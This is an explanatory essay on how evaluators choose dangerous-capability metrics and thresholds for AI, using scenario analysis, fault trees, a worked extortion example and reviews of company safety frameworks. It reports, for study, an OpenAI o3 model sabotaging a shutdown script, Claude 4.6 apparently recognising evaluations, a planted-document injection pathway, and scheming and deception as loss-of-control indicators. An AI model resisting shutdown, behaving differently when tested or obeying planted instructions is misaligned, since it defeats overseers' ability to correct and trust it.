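# Choosing dangerous-capability metrics for AI with scenario analysis and structured exercises

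## What capability metrics are for, and why choosing them is difficult

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could contribute to serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. AI developers run these tests before they release a system, and government institutes and independent organisations run them too. Each test yields a metric, which is a quantity measured on an AI system or its deployment, such as a benchmark score or the rate at which an AI agent takes unauthorised actions. If a metric reaches a threshold, the value at which an agreed response is due, a developer may hold the system back or add safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, points out that such assessments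 determine whether systems costing billions of dollars can be deployed.

Evaluators could measure hundreds of things about a system, but few have a known relation to harm once the system is in use. Scenario analysis and structured exercises, in which people play through a crisis, are possible ways to choose what to measure.

The capture-the-flag challenge is a standard test in cybersecurity. Testers set up a computer with a deliberate weakness and hide a short string of text, the flag, on it. The AI system gets a command line and a limited budget, and it succeeds if it returns the string. If testers repeat this over forty challenges of rising difficulty, the share solved is a metric of how well the system can break into computers.

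### From capability to harm

A high score on that test is evidence of a capability, but it doesn't follow that the system will break into anything, or that anyone will be worse off if it does. Harm also depends on the model's propensities and its surroundings. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the European Union document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats both separately from capabilities, which are what a model can do. Propensities are a model's inclinations, such as a tendency to deceive or to disregard the law. Its surroundings include the tools it can reach, how the developer releases it, how closely people oversee it, how easily a user can remove its guardrails, and how many malicious actors want to use it.

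If one firm puts a model behind a help page, where it can only answer questions about parcels, and another gives the same model passwords and a command line inside a hospital's network, its capture-the-flag score is the same in both places, but the hospital deployment is plainly riskier. Which of the model's propensities matters also depends on how it is used. Its tendency to refuse matters when a criminal directs it, because the criminal supplies the intention, while its own tendency to overstep matters more when it works unattended as an agent. Casper and Mindermann recommend testing for propensities as well as capabilities, but concede that the science of measuring either is immature and that developers often discover unexpected ones after release.

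Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers say it measures, and predictive validity is the degree to which a metric forecasts a later outcome of interest. A test can have the first without the second. Suppose capture-the-flag scores perfectly measure skill at breaking into computer systems, but the gangs who extort companies already have more break-ins than they can use and are short of people who can negotiate a ransom and launder it. A model that doubled the supply of break-ins would then add little to the damage, so a rise in scores would not predict a matching rise in losses.

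A metric can also track harm without testing attacking skill. An inexpensive general-knowledge benchmark, for example, might track harm reasonably well because models that score higher on it also do better at whichever step of an attack matters. Such a metric is useful only while that correlation holds, and its users may get no warning when it stops holding.

Samwald and colleagues set a standard of "external validity" for evaluations, meaning that results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test environment. Developers can show this by documenting how the test environment differs from real conditions. The standard is sensible, but predictive validity also requires results to predict how much damage the model's behaviour causes.

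### The selection problem and its criteria

Given many candidate metrics, which ones improve a forecast of harm under stated deployment conditions? The question has a precise form. Let *h* be 1 if a specified harm occurs within a specified period and 0 if it doesn't. Let *p₀* be the probability that a forecaster gives to the harm, knowing the deployment conditions and everything else already to hand, and let *p_M* be the probability the same forecaster gives after also seeing metric *M*. Scoring forecasts by their squared error, a common rule known as the Brier score, the value of the metric is

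value of *M* = E[(*p₀* − *h*)²] − E[(*p_M* − *h*)²]

where E stands for the average over cases.

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster gives each of ten systems a 20% chance of playing a part in a damaging attack within a year, and two of them do. The average squared error is 0.16. If a metric had split the systems into five high scorers and five low scorers, the forecaster might have raised the first group to 40% and lowered the second to zero. If both systems involved in attacks were high scorers, the error would have been 0.12, so the metric's value would be the reduction of 0.04. A test that all ten systems pass has no value here because it doesn't change the forecast, even if it accurately measures a dangerous skill. A second benchmark also adds nothing if its scores rise in step with those of one the forecaster has already seen. Because the forecast is for particular deployment conditions,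 a metric that improves it when a model is available only through a chat interface may not do so once the developer releases the weights for anyone to download.

Nobody can carry out this calculation for the harms that matter most, because it needs a run of cases with known outcomes, and catastrophes are rare or have yet to happen. Engineers in other fields deal with a lack of cases by adding up the failure rates of parts. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this works where people can specify and bound the ways a machine may fail, as in nuclear power and aerospace. They say general-purpose AI in open-ended settings doesn't meet that condition. People have to fill some of the gap with judgement, and the practical question is how to make that judgement disciplined.

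Besides predicting well, a metric has to change early enough for people to act. A count of successful attacks may predict further attacks very well, but it rises only after the first victims have been harmed, and some safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from a determined thief, take a long time to prepare. A metric also has to require few enough resources to be measured repeatedly, since developers test many versions of a model and, under the EU Code, run lighter checks throughout its life. Finally, it has to distinguish between systems, which a saturated benchmark no longer does.

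A metric also has to be hard to manipulate. Developers can train towards a test, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. Casper and Mindermann cite Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, which tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and found that the model's outputs often included remarks that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that its tests could not give reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was.

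These criteria conflict, most clearly prediction and cost. Karnofsky (2024) illustrates this in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. His tripwires are capabilities dangerous enough to call for strong and possibly costly safeguards, and for each he proposes a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For weapons, a limit eval would have the model guide an amateur through every step of a harmless task as difficult as producing a chemical or biological weapon. Such a test closely resembles the feared event, but it is slower and more expensive than a question-and-answer quiz about pathogens, which resembles the event much less.

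Karnofsky's solution is to use cheap tests of abilities that a model would need in order to pass the expensive one. If a model can't answer quiz questions, it almost certainly can't coach the amateur, so a low score is informative. A high score tells the evaluator very little, because knowing the answers falls far short of getting a nervous beginner through months of laboratory work. The cheap tests are therefore useful only while models fail them. Models mostly did fail in 2024, but by July 2026, according to Casper and Mindermann, several developers were reporting that their evaluations no longer ruled out a "high" level of biological misuse risk. Karnofsky admits that even a limit eval is inconclusive, because a model might pass in a controlled setting and still not raise the danger outside it. Once a model passes, he advises assuming that the capability may well be present and acting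 on that assumption.

### Scenario analysis, tabletop exercises and wargames

In scenario analysis, people write down a chain of events that leads from an AI system, its users and its setting to a harm, and ask what has to be true at each step. In an extortion scenario, a gang might get access to a model, get past its refusals, find a way into a company's network, move from machine to machine, encrypt the files, and collect payment. Once analysts attach probabilities, frequencies and sizes of harm to the steps, the scenario becomes a risk model. According to Jackson and colleagues, the first large application of this approach was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which broke a reactor accident into smaller events, gave each a probability, and combined them. Scenario analysis helps people choose metrics because each step can suggest something to measure. A bottleneck,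 a step whose low chance of success limits the whole chain, is a promising place to measure. Such techniques are routine in nuclear safety and flight control, but Casper and Mindermann find that AI risk assessors do not yet use them widely.

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants play decision-makers facing a developing scenario. A facilitator might tell a hospital's head of security, a regulator and a manager at an AI developer that patient records have become unreadable and that an AI agent seems to be involved. The facilitator gives them more news every half hour, and they discuss what they would do. No one plays the attacker, and the story mostly follows the facilitator's script. The exercise is cheap, and it puts people with different jobs in one room. It might help in choosing metrics by showing which information the participants ask for and whether any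 number would have changed a decision.

In a wargame, opposing players make decisions that change what happens next. One team picks a target and a method, the other moves its staff and money, and each has to respond to what the other did. Adjudication is the use of rules or judgement to settle the consequences of these moves, such as whether a break-in worked. It needs closer scrutiny than any other part of a wargame. If the umpire's table already doubles the attacker's chances when the attacker has a better model, the game will show that better models matter regardless of what the players do. A wargame can add evidence of how players adapt, for example when an attacker drops the step that everyone was measuring and finds a way around it.

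### How developers choose metrics now

Most thresholds in use come from safety frameworks, the policies in which AI companies describe how they identify and limit catastrophic risk. Their basic rule is that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place. In principle, a company starts from a threat model, an account of who might do what harm and how, and works back to a key risk indicator, a metric chosen to help estimate a particular factor in a risk model. When Karnofsky looked at the early frameworks, published between late 2023 and mid-2024, none of the companies had explained the method behind its thresholds. He didn't fault them for this, because thorough research might have taken years, and models would have kept improving in the meantime.

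A year later, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest 34%. On risk modelling, Meta scored 41%, xAI 31%, and the rest between 4% and 29%. Only Meta and xAI had published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways, and neither had attached probabilities or severities to them. So none of the twelve had published a risk model as defined above.

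Meta's framework shows the reasoning from harm to metric most clearly. One outcome it aims to prevent is the automated compromise of a large company's network that follows best security practice. In the matching scenario, the AI carries out the whole operation, from entry to theft or ransom, either in a short time or for much less than it would cost on the black market. The enabling capability is reliable, professional-level success at complex capture-the-flag challenges. The framework thus derives the test from the scenario, but in a single large step. The test is built around deliberately planted weaknesses, although the network in the scenario is fully patched, and the framework's table doesn't link success rates to the probability of the outcome. xAI sets out five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon and identifies the critical ones, an approach that Stelling and colleagues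 rate as the leading practice in the industry.

Other companies have some of these elements but don't connect them. NVIDIA defines risk as likelihood times severity times observability, with no apparent link to scenarios. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms in words and publishes no risk models. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on quantitative thresholds, most of them relying on phrases like "meaningful uplift" without saying how much is meaningful. (Uplift is the change that AI assistance causes in what people achieve, or in estimated risk.) OpenAI is a partial exception because one of its thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on tracking conditions outside the model, such as attackers' skills, although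 a forecast of harm depends on those conditions as much as on the model.

The review has limits that its authors acknowledge. They scored published documents, so a company with an elaborate private risk model would get no credit for it. They checked whether a commitment existed but could not judge its quality. They worked at SaferAI, which promotes this style of risk management and helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework. The low totals partly reflect a demanding standard. The observation that no probabilities were published doesn't depend on the scoring.

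Companies have also revised their frameworks since. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and note that version 3 followed in February 2026, too late to affect their scores. Casper and Mindermann cite a 2026 framework from Meta, and observe that some companies have changed their frameworks when a model crossed an earlier risk threshold or when a regulation took effect. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, scored above the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. It is not established whether these scores led xAI to remove the thresholds, but thresholds based on a published estimate of risk would have been harder to remove without an explanation.

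### What the EU Code requires

The EU Code turns parts of this practice into commitments. It is voluntary (Future of Life Institute, *Code of Practice Explorer*), and the European Commission describes its safety and security chapter as relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Signatories agree to develop risk scenarios for each systemic risk they identify (Measure 2.2), evaluate the model (3.2), model the risk by building on the scenarios (3.3), and estimate the probability and severity of harm (3.4). They also agree to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, to which they may add propensities or risk estimates (4.1). They must also justify how using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable. To do this properly, a company would have to solve the selection problem, or at least argue for an answer to it.

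Measure 3.3 calls for risk modelling methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary explains as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, but Samwald and colleagues name no method that qualifies. Measure 3.4 accepts numerical estimates, but it also accepts a single word such as "moderate". Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, conclude that the field has no consensus on what the state of the art is. They find the same lack of detail in California's SB 53 and in the commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the available frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for systems whose abilities vary with prompts and tools, and reports that most organisations do not systematically list misuse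 scenarios.

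## How a scenario is turned into a list of things to measure

SaferAI, whose researchers scored the twelve company frameworks, has published a procedure that companies can use to derive metrics from scenarios. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe six stages: choosing scenarios, breaking each one into quantities that experts can estimate, estimating the baseline risk, picking key risk indicators, using these to estimate uplift, and combining the results into a figure for the whole scenario, such as the chance that yearly damage exceeds a given sum. They developed the procedure on cyberattacks and also intend it for weapons, manipulation and loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system).

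### From a scenario to a metric

Murray and colleagues build scenarios by combining three lists: attackers, targets and means of attack. Five kinds of attacker, six kinds of target and four means of attack would already make 120 combinations, so the analysts keep the most relevant few to represent the rest. Murray and colleagues advise taking the lists from established taxonomies so that another team can repeat the work. Choosing which combinations to keep is still a judgement, however, and the procedure can only produce metrics that bear on some part of a scenario the analysts kept.

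Each scenario then becomes a multiplication:

expected harm per year = *N* × *a* × (*p₁* × *p₂* × … × *pₙ*) × *D*

Here *N* is the number of attackers, *a* is the number of attempts each makes in a year, *p₁* to *pₙ* are the chances of getting through each of the attack's *n* steps after getting through the earlier ones, and *D* is the damage from one success. An analyst who uses the success rates of attackers in general will probably set the later figures too low, because the incompetent attackers have dropped out by then. Each step also has to be narrow enough for a single test to measure. "Break into the network" is too broad if it covers both fooling an employee and exploiting unpatched software.

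Next the analysts look for bottleneck steps, which Murray and colleagues define as steps with a low probability of success. They contrast this with a study by Rodriguez and others (2025), who drew on more than 12,000 real cyber incidents involving AI and called a step a bottleneck if it used at least a tenth of the resources the attack required. The two definitions can pick out different steps. For example, a step might succeed nineteen times in twenty but take a skilled person three weeks. If an AI system does it overnight, the probability hardly changes, but the gang can now attack many more companies, which raises *a*. Murray and colleagues prefer probability because they think it applies across more kinds of risk. That seems reasonable as long as the analyst also considers how AI changes the number of attempts, which is easy to forget when focusing on the steps.

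For each bottleneck, the analyst then has to work out what stops attackers now and whether a model could supply what they lack. If the obstacle is that attackers write clumsy emails in the victim's language, a model that writes well would remove it. A direct metric would be the share of employees who click on the model's emails in a trial that their company has agreed to, and a cheaper one would be a panel's rating of the same emails. If the obstacle is that the company keeps its backups on disconnected tapes in another city, a better model makes little difference, and testing that step would be wasted effort however unlikely attackers are to complete it. Sometimes the obstacle is that few criminals think an attack is worth the trouble. Then the useful metric may be something other than a capability score, such as the cost of one attempt with the model's help or the rate at which the model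 refuses.

Murray and colleagues argue that the model is useful even before anyone puts numbers in it, because it shows where the uncertainty is greatest and so where another evaluation would help most. It also brings together capabilities that evaluators usually test separately, which matters because two abilities that look harmless in isolation may together let an attacker complete a whole chain of steps.

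### Fault trees, event trees and the search for hazards

Safety engineers draw these chains as fault trees or event trees, which Jackson and colleagues define in their review of risk modelling. A fault tree starts with the unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works backwards to the combinations of smaller events that could produce it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough. If two events are independent and have probabilities *x* and *y*, the probability that both happen (AND) is *xy*, and the probability that at least one happens (OR) is 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, such as a pipe break in a reactor, and branches at each later point where a safety system or an operator either succeeds or fails.

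An engineer can also use a fault tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the top event. A metric for a step that belongs to every minimal cut set stays relevant when attackers change their method, because they can't bypass that step as they could one that belongs to only one set.

Both kinds of tree begin with an event that somebody has already thought of. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to find such events more systematically by starting with the AI system itself. They divide its characteristics, which they call aspects, into capabilities, domain knowledge (such as what the system knows about biology or computer security), affordances (the inputs, tools and surroundings through which it can act) and impact domains (the parts of society and nature where harm would occur).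 Each of these four headings is divided into groups of aspects, then single aspects, then clusters of hazards, then individual hazards. Assessors go through the taxonomy and write scenarios for each entry. They can also borrow ideas from outside catalogues. For example, the phishing entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, might suggest AI-written phishing as a hazard under knowledge of psychology.

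For each aspect, the assessors hold everything else about the system fixed and imagine that aspect at the highest level it could plausibly reach. They then ask what new harm becomes possible, and at what level. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. It leads to metrics as directly as looking for the weakest step in a chain does, even though nobody has drawn a chain at this stage. If a certain level of planning ability would open a new route to harm, for example, planning ability is worth tracking up to that level. The assessors also consider aspects in pairs, and look for harm from incompetence as well as from competence. An AI system that plans well but misunderstands a safety instruction can do damage by carrying out a bad plan well. A list of attackers, targets and means of attack would not readily produce this case, because it involves no attacker.

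Then they trace forwards from each hazard with event trees and backwards from harms with fault trees. One of their examples begins with an affordance-like feature, the system's ability to add outside documents to its own reference store. Someone plants a document with hidden instructions, the system stores it, a later query retrieves it, and the system forwards confidential data to a stranger. This suggests using the share of planted instructions that the system follows as a metric. A question-and-answer test of the system's knowledge would not measure this.

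Breadth has drawbacks. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios "systematic, but potentially overwhelming", and Wisakanto and colleagues accept that their broad coverage leaves less depth on any single pathway. They also let assessors decide when they have sampled an aspect enough, provided that they write down why. Expert reviewers liked the approach, especially the tracing in both directions. But the workbook was an alpha version in early user testing, and Wisakanto and colleagues leave for future work studies of its hazard coverage and of whether different assessors reach consistent results. A taxonomy plausibly helps people find hazards they would otherwise miss, but for AI this is still mostly untested.

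### A worked example

Suppose an extortion gang must enter a company's network, gain administrator rights, destroy the backups so that the company can't restore its files, and collect the ransom. If the chances of completing these four steps are 0.9, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.8 (invented numbers), the chance of completing all four is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.0108, so 1,000 attempts would give 10.8 successes on average.

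An event tree of the same figures shows where the attempts end. Of the 1,000, 900 get into the network, 270 gain administrator rights, 13.5 destroy the backups and 10.8 end in payment. The administrator step stops 630 attempts and the backup step only 256.5, but far fewer attempts reach the backup step. Counting failed attacks would therefore wrongly suggest that administrator rights were the main obstacle.

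AI could help the gang in one of three ways. Raising the chance of destroying the backups from 0.05 to 0.25 would give 54 successes, raising the chance of gaining administrator rights from 0.3 to 0.6 would give 21.6, and making attacks so cheap that the gang attempts three times as many would give 32.4. An evaluator who can use only one metric should therefore test how well the model destroys backups.

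The backup step ranks first because its probability has the most room to rise. In a plain chain, doubling the probability of any step doubles the result. But a probability can't go above 1, so an AI system's help with entry could multiply the gang's successes by at most 1.11, and its help with collecting payment by at most 1.25. The limit is 3.3 for administrator rights and 20 for the backups. The number of attempts has no such limit, which is a good reason to keep metrics of cost and access on the list. The model may not reach these limits, though. If it could raise the probability of the backup step only to 0.1, the successes would double, just as they do with the improvement in administrator rights, and there would be no reason to prefer one test to the other.

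The list also goes out of date. Once a model destroys backups nearly every time, the gang succeeds about 216 times in 1,000. Further progress on that test doesn't raise this rate, and getting administrator rights becomes the bottleneck.

Suppose next that the analyst has overlooked a second method. A gang that can't destroy the backups can instead steal embarrassing records and threaten to publish them. Assume that the gang tries both methods and that the threat works with probability 0.2, independently of the attempt on the backups. The third step now succeeds if either method does, so its probability is 1 − (0.95 × 0.8) = 0.24, and the gang already succeeds 51.8 times without AI's help. Raising the chance of destroying the backups to 0.25 raises the step's probability to 1 − (0.75 × 0.8) = 0.4.

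| What AI changes | Successes per 1,000 original attempts, backups only | Successes when the gang can also threaten to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.8 | 51.8 |
| Destroying backups, 0.05 to 0.25 | 54 (5 times as many) | 86.4 (1.67 times) |
| Administrator rights, 0.3 to 0.6 | 21.6 (2 times) | 103.7 (2 times) |
| Three times as many attempts | 32.4 (3 times) | 155.5 (3 times) |

The same improvement in destroying backups now multiplies the gang's successes by 1.67 instead of 5, so the metric that ranked first now ranks last. If the gang had time for only one method, the factor would fall to 1.25, because the gang would choose the threat to publish until destroying backups had a better than 0.2 chance of working. The other two changes keep their factors of 2 and 3 because every route to payment begins with an attempt and needs administrator rights. In fault-tree terms, gaining administrator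 rights belongs to both cut sets and destroying the backups belongs to only one.

If the model helps with both backups and administrator rights, the original chain gives 108 successes, ten times the baseline. The same model would usually help with both, but an evaluator who reports the two results separately, as a fivefold and a twofold increase, may miss the combined effect.

Some methods cannot detect differences this small between metrics. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors place likelihoods in broad bands that differ by orders of magnitude, which avoids false precision about events that have never happened. But a band from one in a hundred to one in ten would hide a fivefold increase in the chance of success per attempt, from 1.08% to 5.4%. Assessors can use such bands to decide which scenarios deserve attention, but the bands are too coarse for choosing between tests within one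 scenario.

### Letting a computer search for the variables that matter

In the example, an analyst changed one assumption at a time. This becomes impractical with a dozen uncertain assumptions that may combine. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies scenario planning for AI governance, estimates that people can reason through about four to six parameters by hand. It cites a study of EU competition law in which the parameters had 486 possible combinations. Because there were so many, the researchers considered most of the parameters one at a time and missed how they act together.

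Scenario discovery, which Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert described in 2010, starts with a model that calculates an outcome from a set of assumptions. A computer runs the model thousands of times, each time with a different combination of assumptions, and marks each run as bad or acceptable by a rule fixed beforehand. An algorithm then searches for a simple condition, usually limits on two or three variables, that separates the bad runs from the others. Analysts judge the condition by its coverage, which is the share of all bad runs that meet it, and its density, which is the share of runs meeting it that are bad. The variables in a condition with high coverage and high density are natural candidates for metrics, because knowing their values helps most in telling which kind of future is under way.

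The extortion example is small enough to do this on paper. Each of the three changes either happens or doesn't, which gives eight combinations, and an outcome counts as bad if the gang succeeds more than 50 times. Without the threat to publish, five of the eight combinations are bad. Four of those five include the improved backup destruction, and all four combinations with that improvement are bad. So the condition "the model is good at destroying backups" has 80% coverage and 100% density, and a test of that skill would be an excellent metric. When the threat to publish is included, all eight combinations are bad, so the test no longer helps predict whether an outcome will be bad.

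Scenario discovery needs, above all, a calculation that people have reason to trust, and AI risk models lack one. Murray and colleagues have models that a computer can run, drawing values at random from the ranges that experts give and recalculating the damage many times. An analyst could already apply scenario discovery to those runs. But the runs don't vary the steps or their connections, which were fixed when the analysts drew them, and Murray and colleagues note that there is little data on realised harm to check a model against. The search would therefore find the variables that matter most in the experts' picture of an attack, which may not be the ones that matter most in a real attack. For wider scenarios, in which governments and companies respond to one another, there is no model to run.

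Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, described the future of AI using 14 dimensions, such as the speed of progress and the strength of international governance. Each dimension could take three or four values, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. They asked experts to rate the likelihood and impact of every value, averaged the ratings for pairs of values, removed pairs that contradicted each other, and grouped what remained. This looks similar to methods that calculate an outcome for each combination and then separate the bad runs from the good ones, but it calculates no outcomes. Convergence Analysis points out that the resulting scenarios are only as accurate as the experts' forecasts.

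### Indicators and warnings

Intelligence analysts have long had to choose what to watch without a model they could run. During the Cold War, US analysts listed things that an enemy would probably do before an attack, such as moving troops or building up equipment, and then watched for them. Each item on the list is called an indicator, and evidence that it is happening is called an indication. The approach, known as indications and warning, suits feared events that are rare but need visible preparation.

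The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, applied this method to AI in February 2026. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) draws mainly on four closed meetings of AI companies, safety researchers and policy experts held between April and October 2025, along with interviews and two tabletop exercises. It proposes seven indicators: scheming (secretly pursuing other goals while appearing obedient), manipulation of vulnerable people or operators, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a wrong goal that happened to produce the right behaviour in training), and gradual drift in a model's behaviour after release. It also sets five warning levels above a baseline of zero.

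| Level | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent incidents across deployments, two or more indicators in one system, or growing frequency and sophistication |
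| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms broken, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

This adds to the analysis of attack chains by covering what AI systems do unprompted. Some of the indicators are easy to turn into metrics. To track unauthorised acquisition of resources, a company can count unusual requests for permissions or unexpected network connections. For self-preservation, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 initial trials. Clearer instructions reduced such sabotage in later tests but did not eliminate it for every model. Sabotage rates could be compared across models if the instructions were kept the same.

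The warning levels are harder to use. They use incident counts rather than rates. If companies give agents a hundred times as many tasks next year and the agents misbehave equally often per task, incidents will also increase a hundredfold, and the level may rise even though no system has become less controllable. The count still matters because the public would be exposed to more incidents, but it doesn't separate greater use from worse behaviour, which call for different responses. The levels also have no assigned responses, so they aren't yet thresholds. Some of the indications are also weak evidence of what they are supposed to indicate. For example, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure AI-written code as goal misgeneralisation, citing a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than 7,700 files, but they give no rate for human programmers, who also write insecure code.

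They also report that all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments and in deployed systems. By their own definitions, this rules out levels 0 and 1, although they decline to name a current level. It also means that people can no longer learn much from an indicator's mere presence. An army can't invade without moving its troops, so a general who sees no movement has less reason to worry. Nobody has shown that any of the seven behaviours is similarly necessary for a loss of control, or how much more likely a loss of control becomes as the behaviour grows more frequent. To show either, someone would have to map the steps from the behaviour to the harm, as in a fault tree. Indicators that belong to every cut set of that tree would deserve the closest monitoring.

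Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also acknowledge that by level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale and may act faster than people can respond. A company that wanted time to prepare would have to act on evidence from the lower levels, where the descriptions are least precise.

### What the analysts leave out

All of these methods produce a finite list, which always leaves some scenarios out. Omitted scenarios can only add harm, so the sum of the estimates for the listed scenarios is a lower bound on the total risk, provided that those estimates are right and no scenario is counted twice. Under those conditions, a regulator who finds that the sum exceeds an acceptable limit can conclude that the total risk does too, but a sum below the limit doesn't show that the system is safe.

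The objection has more force for AI than for a reactor. Jackson and colleagues note that language models can fail in ways that hide the error in their output, and that their decision logic is opaque, so an analyst may not recognise a failure even after it happens. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system can find routes to failure that nobody drew in the diagram, and that listing every way AI could cause harm is impossible. Murray and colleagues are less consistent. They say their method is designed to map all possible scenarios, but when choosing scenarios they accept that not all of them can or need to be modelled.

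A defender of scenario analysis can reply that choosing metrics requires less information than estimating total risk. An evaluator who can afford two tests only has to know which two matter most, and an incomplete list might still be in the right order.

Sometimes this is correct. Suppose the analyst studying the extortion gang has also missed dishonest employees, who sell company records 100 times a year with no help from AI. The true number of damaging incidents is then 110.8, not 10.8, so the estimate of total risk is too low by a factor of about ten. But the metrics stay in the same order, because better backup destruction still adds 43.2 successes, tripled attempts add 21.6 and easier access to administrator rights adds 10.8.

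The ranking of the two capability tests can change if the missing scenario depends on one of those capabilities. Suppose spies who want trade secrets also need administrator rights and succeed 40 times a year, with equal damage each time. A model that doubles the chance of gaining those rights then adds 40 successes for the spies and 10.8 for the gang. The total of 50.8 is more than the 43.2 from better backup destruction, so the administrator test should come first. Any omitted scenario of this kind with more than 32.4 successes a year would reverse the order.

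Overlooking a way around the bottleneck distorts the ranking most, even if that route usually fails. Adding a second route that works one time in five moved the backup test from first place to last. The test loses first place to the number of attempts when the second route's chance of success is about 4.8%, roughly the same as that of the route the analyst knew about, and falls behind administrator rights at about 13%. Steps that look like bottlenecks are the most exposed to this error, because even a mediocre alternative would improve on a very low probability of success, and attackers have a strong incentive to look for one.

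So the reply holds only if the analyst has listed all the ways around each supposed bottleneck and all the other scenarios that use the same capability. This is still demanding, but it is much easier to work towards than a list of everything that could go wrong. For example, before paying for a test of how well a model destroys backups, an evaluator could ask a few people who have dealt with extortion gangs how a gang would get its money if the backups survived.

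## Expert estimates that link benchmark scores to harm

A diagram of an attack can show an evaluator which steps to test, but not how much a given score should change an estimate of the damage. In December 2025, SaferAI tried to work this out for cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied SaferAI's six-stage procedure to nine scenarios, using two benchmarks as key risk indicators and expressing the results as yearly losses in dollars. As far as they know, this is one of the first systematic attempts of its kind.

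### Nine models of an attack

Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a means of attack (the "vector"). The researchers kept combinations that were realistic, had often occurred before, didn't duplicate one another, and seemed likely to give AI a noticeable role.

| Attacker | Target | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Smaller companies, regional banks | Phishing, then altering an invoice |
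| One to three people with about $10,000 | Small organisations holding sensitive data | Bought passwords, data theft, extortion |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Small and medium companies | Phishing for passwords to sell |
| Syndicate of about ten with about $1 million | Banks, retailers, telecoms firms | Flooding a service with traffic |
| Syndicate of about ten with about $1 million | Small and medium companies | Ransomware |
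| Syndicate of about ten with about $1 million | Large companies | Ransomware |
| Leading state-level institution | Regional electricity company | Sabotage |
| Leading state-level institution | Multi-state electricity company | Sabotage |
| Top cyber unit of a leading state | Large weapons and aerospace contractor | Espionage with malware that rewrites itself |

The ransomware and sabotage scenarios come in pairs so that the researchers could see whether AI lets attackers move up to larger, better-defended victims.

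Every model uses the multiplication given earlier, with four kinds of risk factor: attackers, yearly attempts, the chance of success and damage. To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues divide the attack into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, which has 14 of them, such as gaining initial access or moving from one machine to another. They assume that an attack succeeds only if every tactic in the model does:

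P(success given *B*) = P(*s₁* given *B*) × P(*s₂* given *s₁* and *B*) × … × P(*sₙ* given *sₙ₋₁* and *B*)

Here *sᵢ* is success at the *i*th tactic and *B* is the AI system's benchmark result. The only earlier tactic that each term takes into account is the one immediately before, which is enough if an attacker must complete all the earlier tactics to reach the next one. The formula does not represent partial success. It allows for alternative techniques within a tactic but not for alternative routes through the whole attack, and overlooking a route around a bottleneck can reverse the ranking of metrics.

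The baseline figures come mostly from police, government, industry and press data covering the last two or three years, and one expert reviewed each baseline model. Data on the success rates of individual steps are rare because attackers publish little about their failures and victims often keep quiet too.

For each factor, an expert gives a best guess and a range, and the researchers fit a probability distribution to these numbers. They use a beta distribution for probabilities, because it only takes values from 0 to 1, and a related distribution called PERT for quantities such as damage. A Monte Carlo simulation then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible yearly losses for each benchmark result.

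### Choosing two benchmarks out of 24

Murray and colleagues wanted indicators that met five criteria:

- AI systems had not yet saturated them.
- The research community had validated them and found them credible.
- They were relevant to the steps of the attacks, and as realistic as possible.
- They had fixed scoring, so that the same score always meant the same ability. This excluded benchmarks on which a language model grades the answers.
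- Their tasks could be ranked by difficulty.

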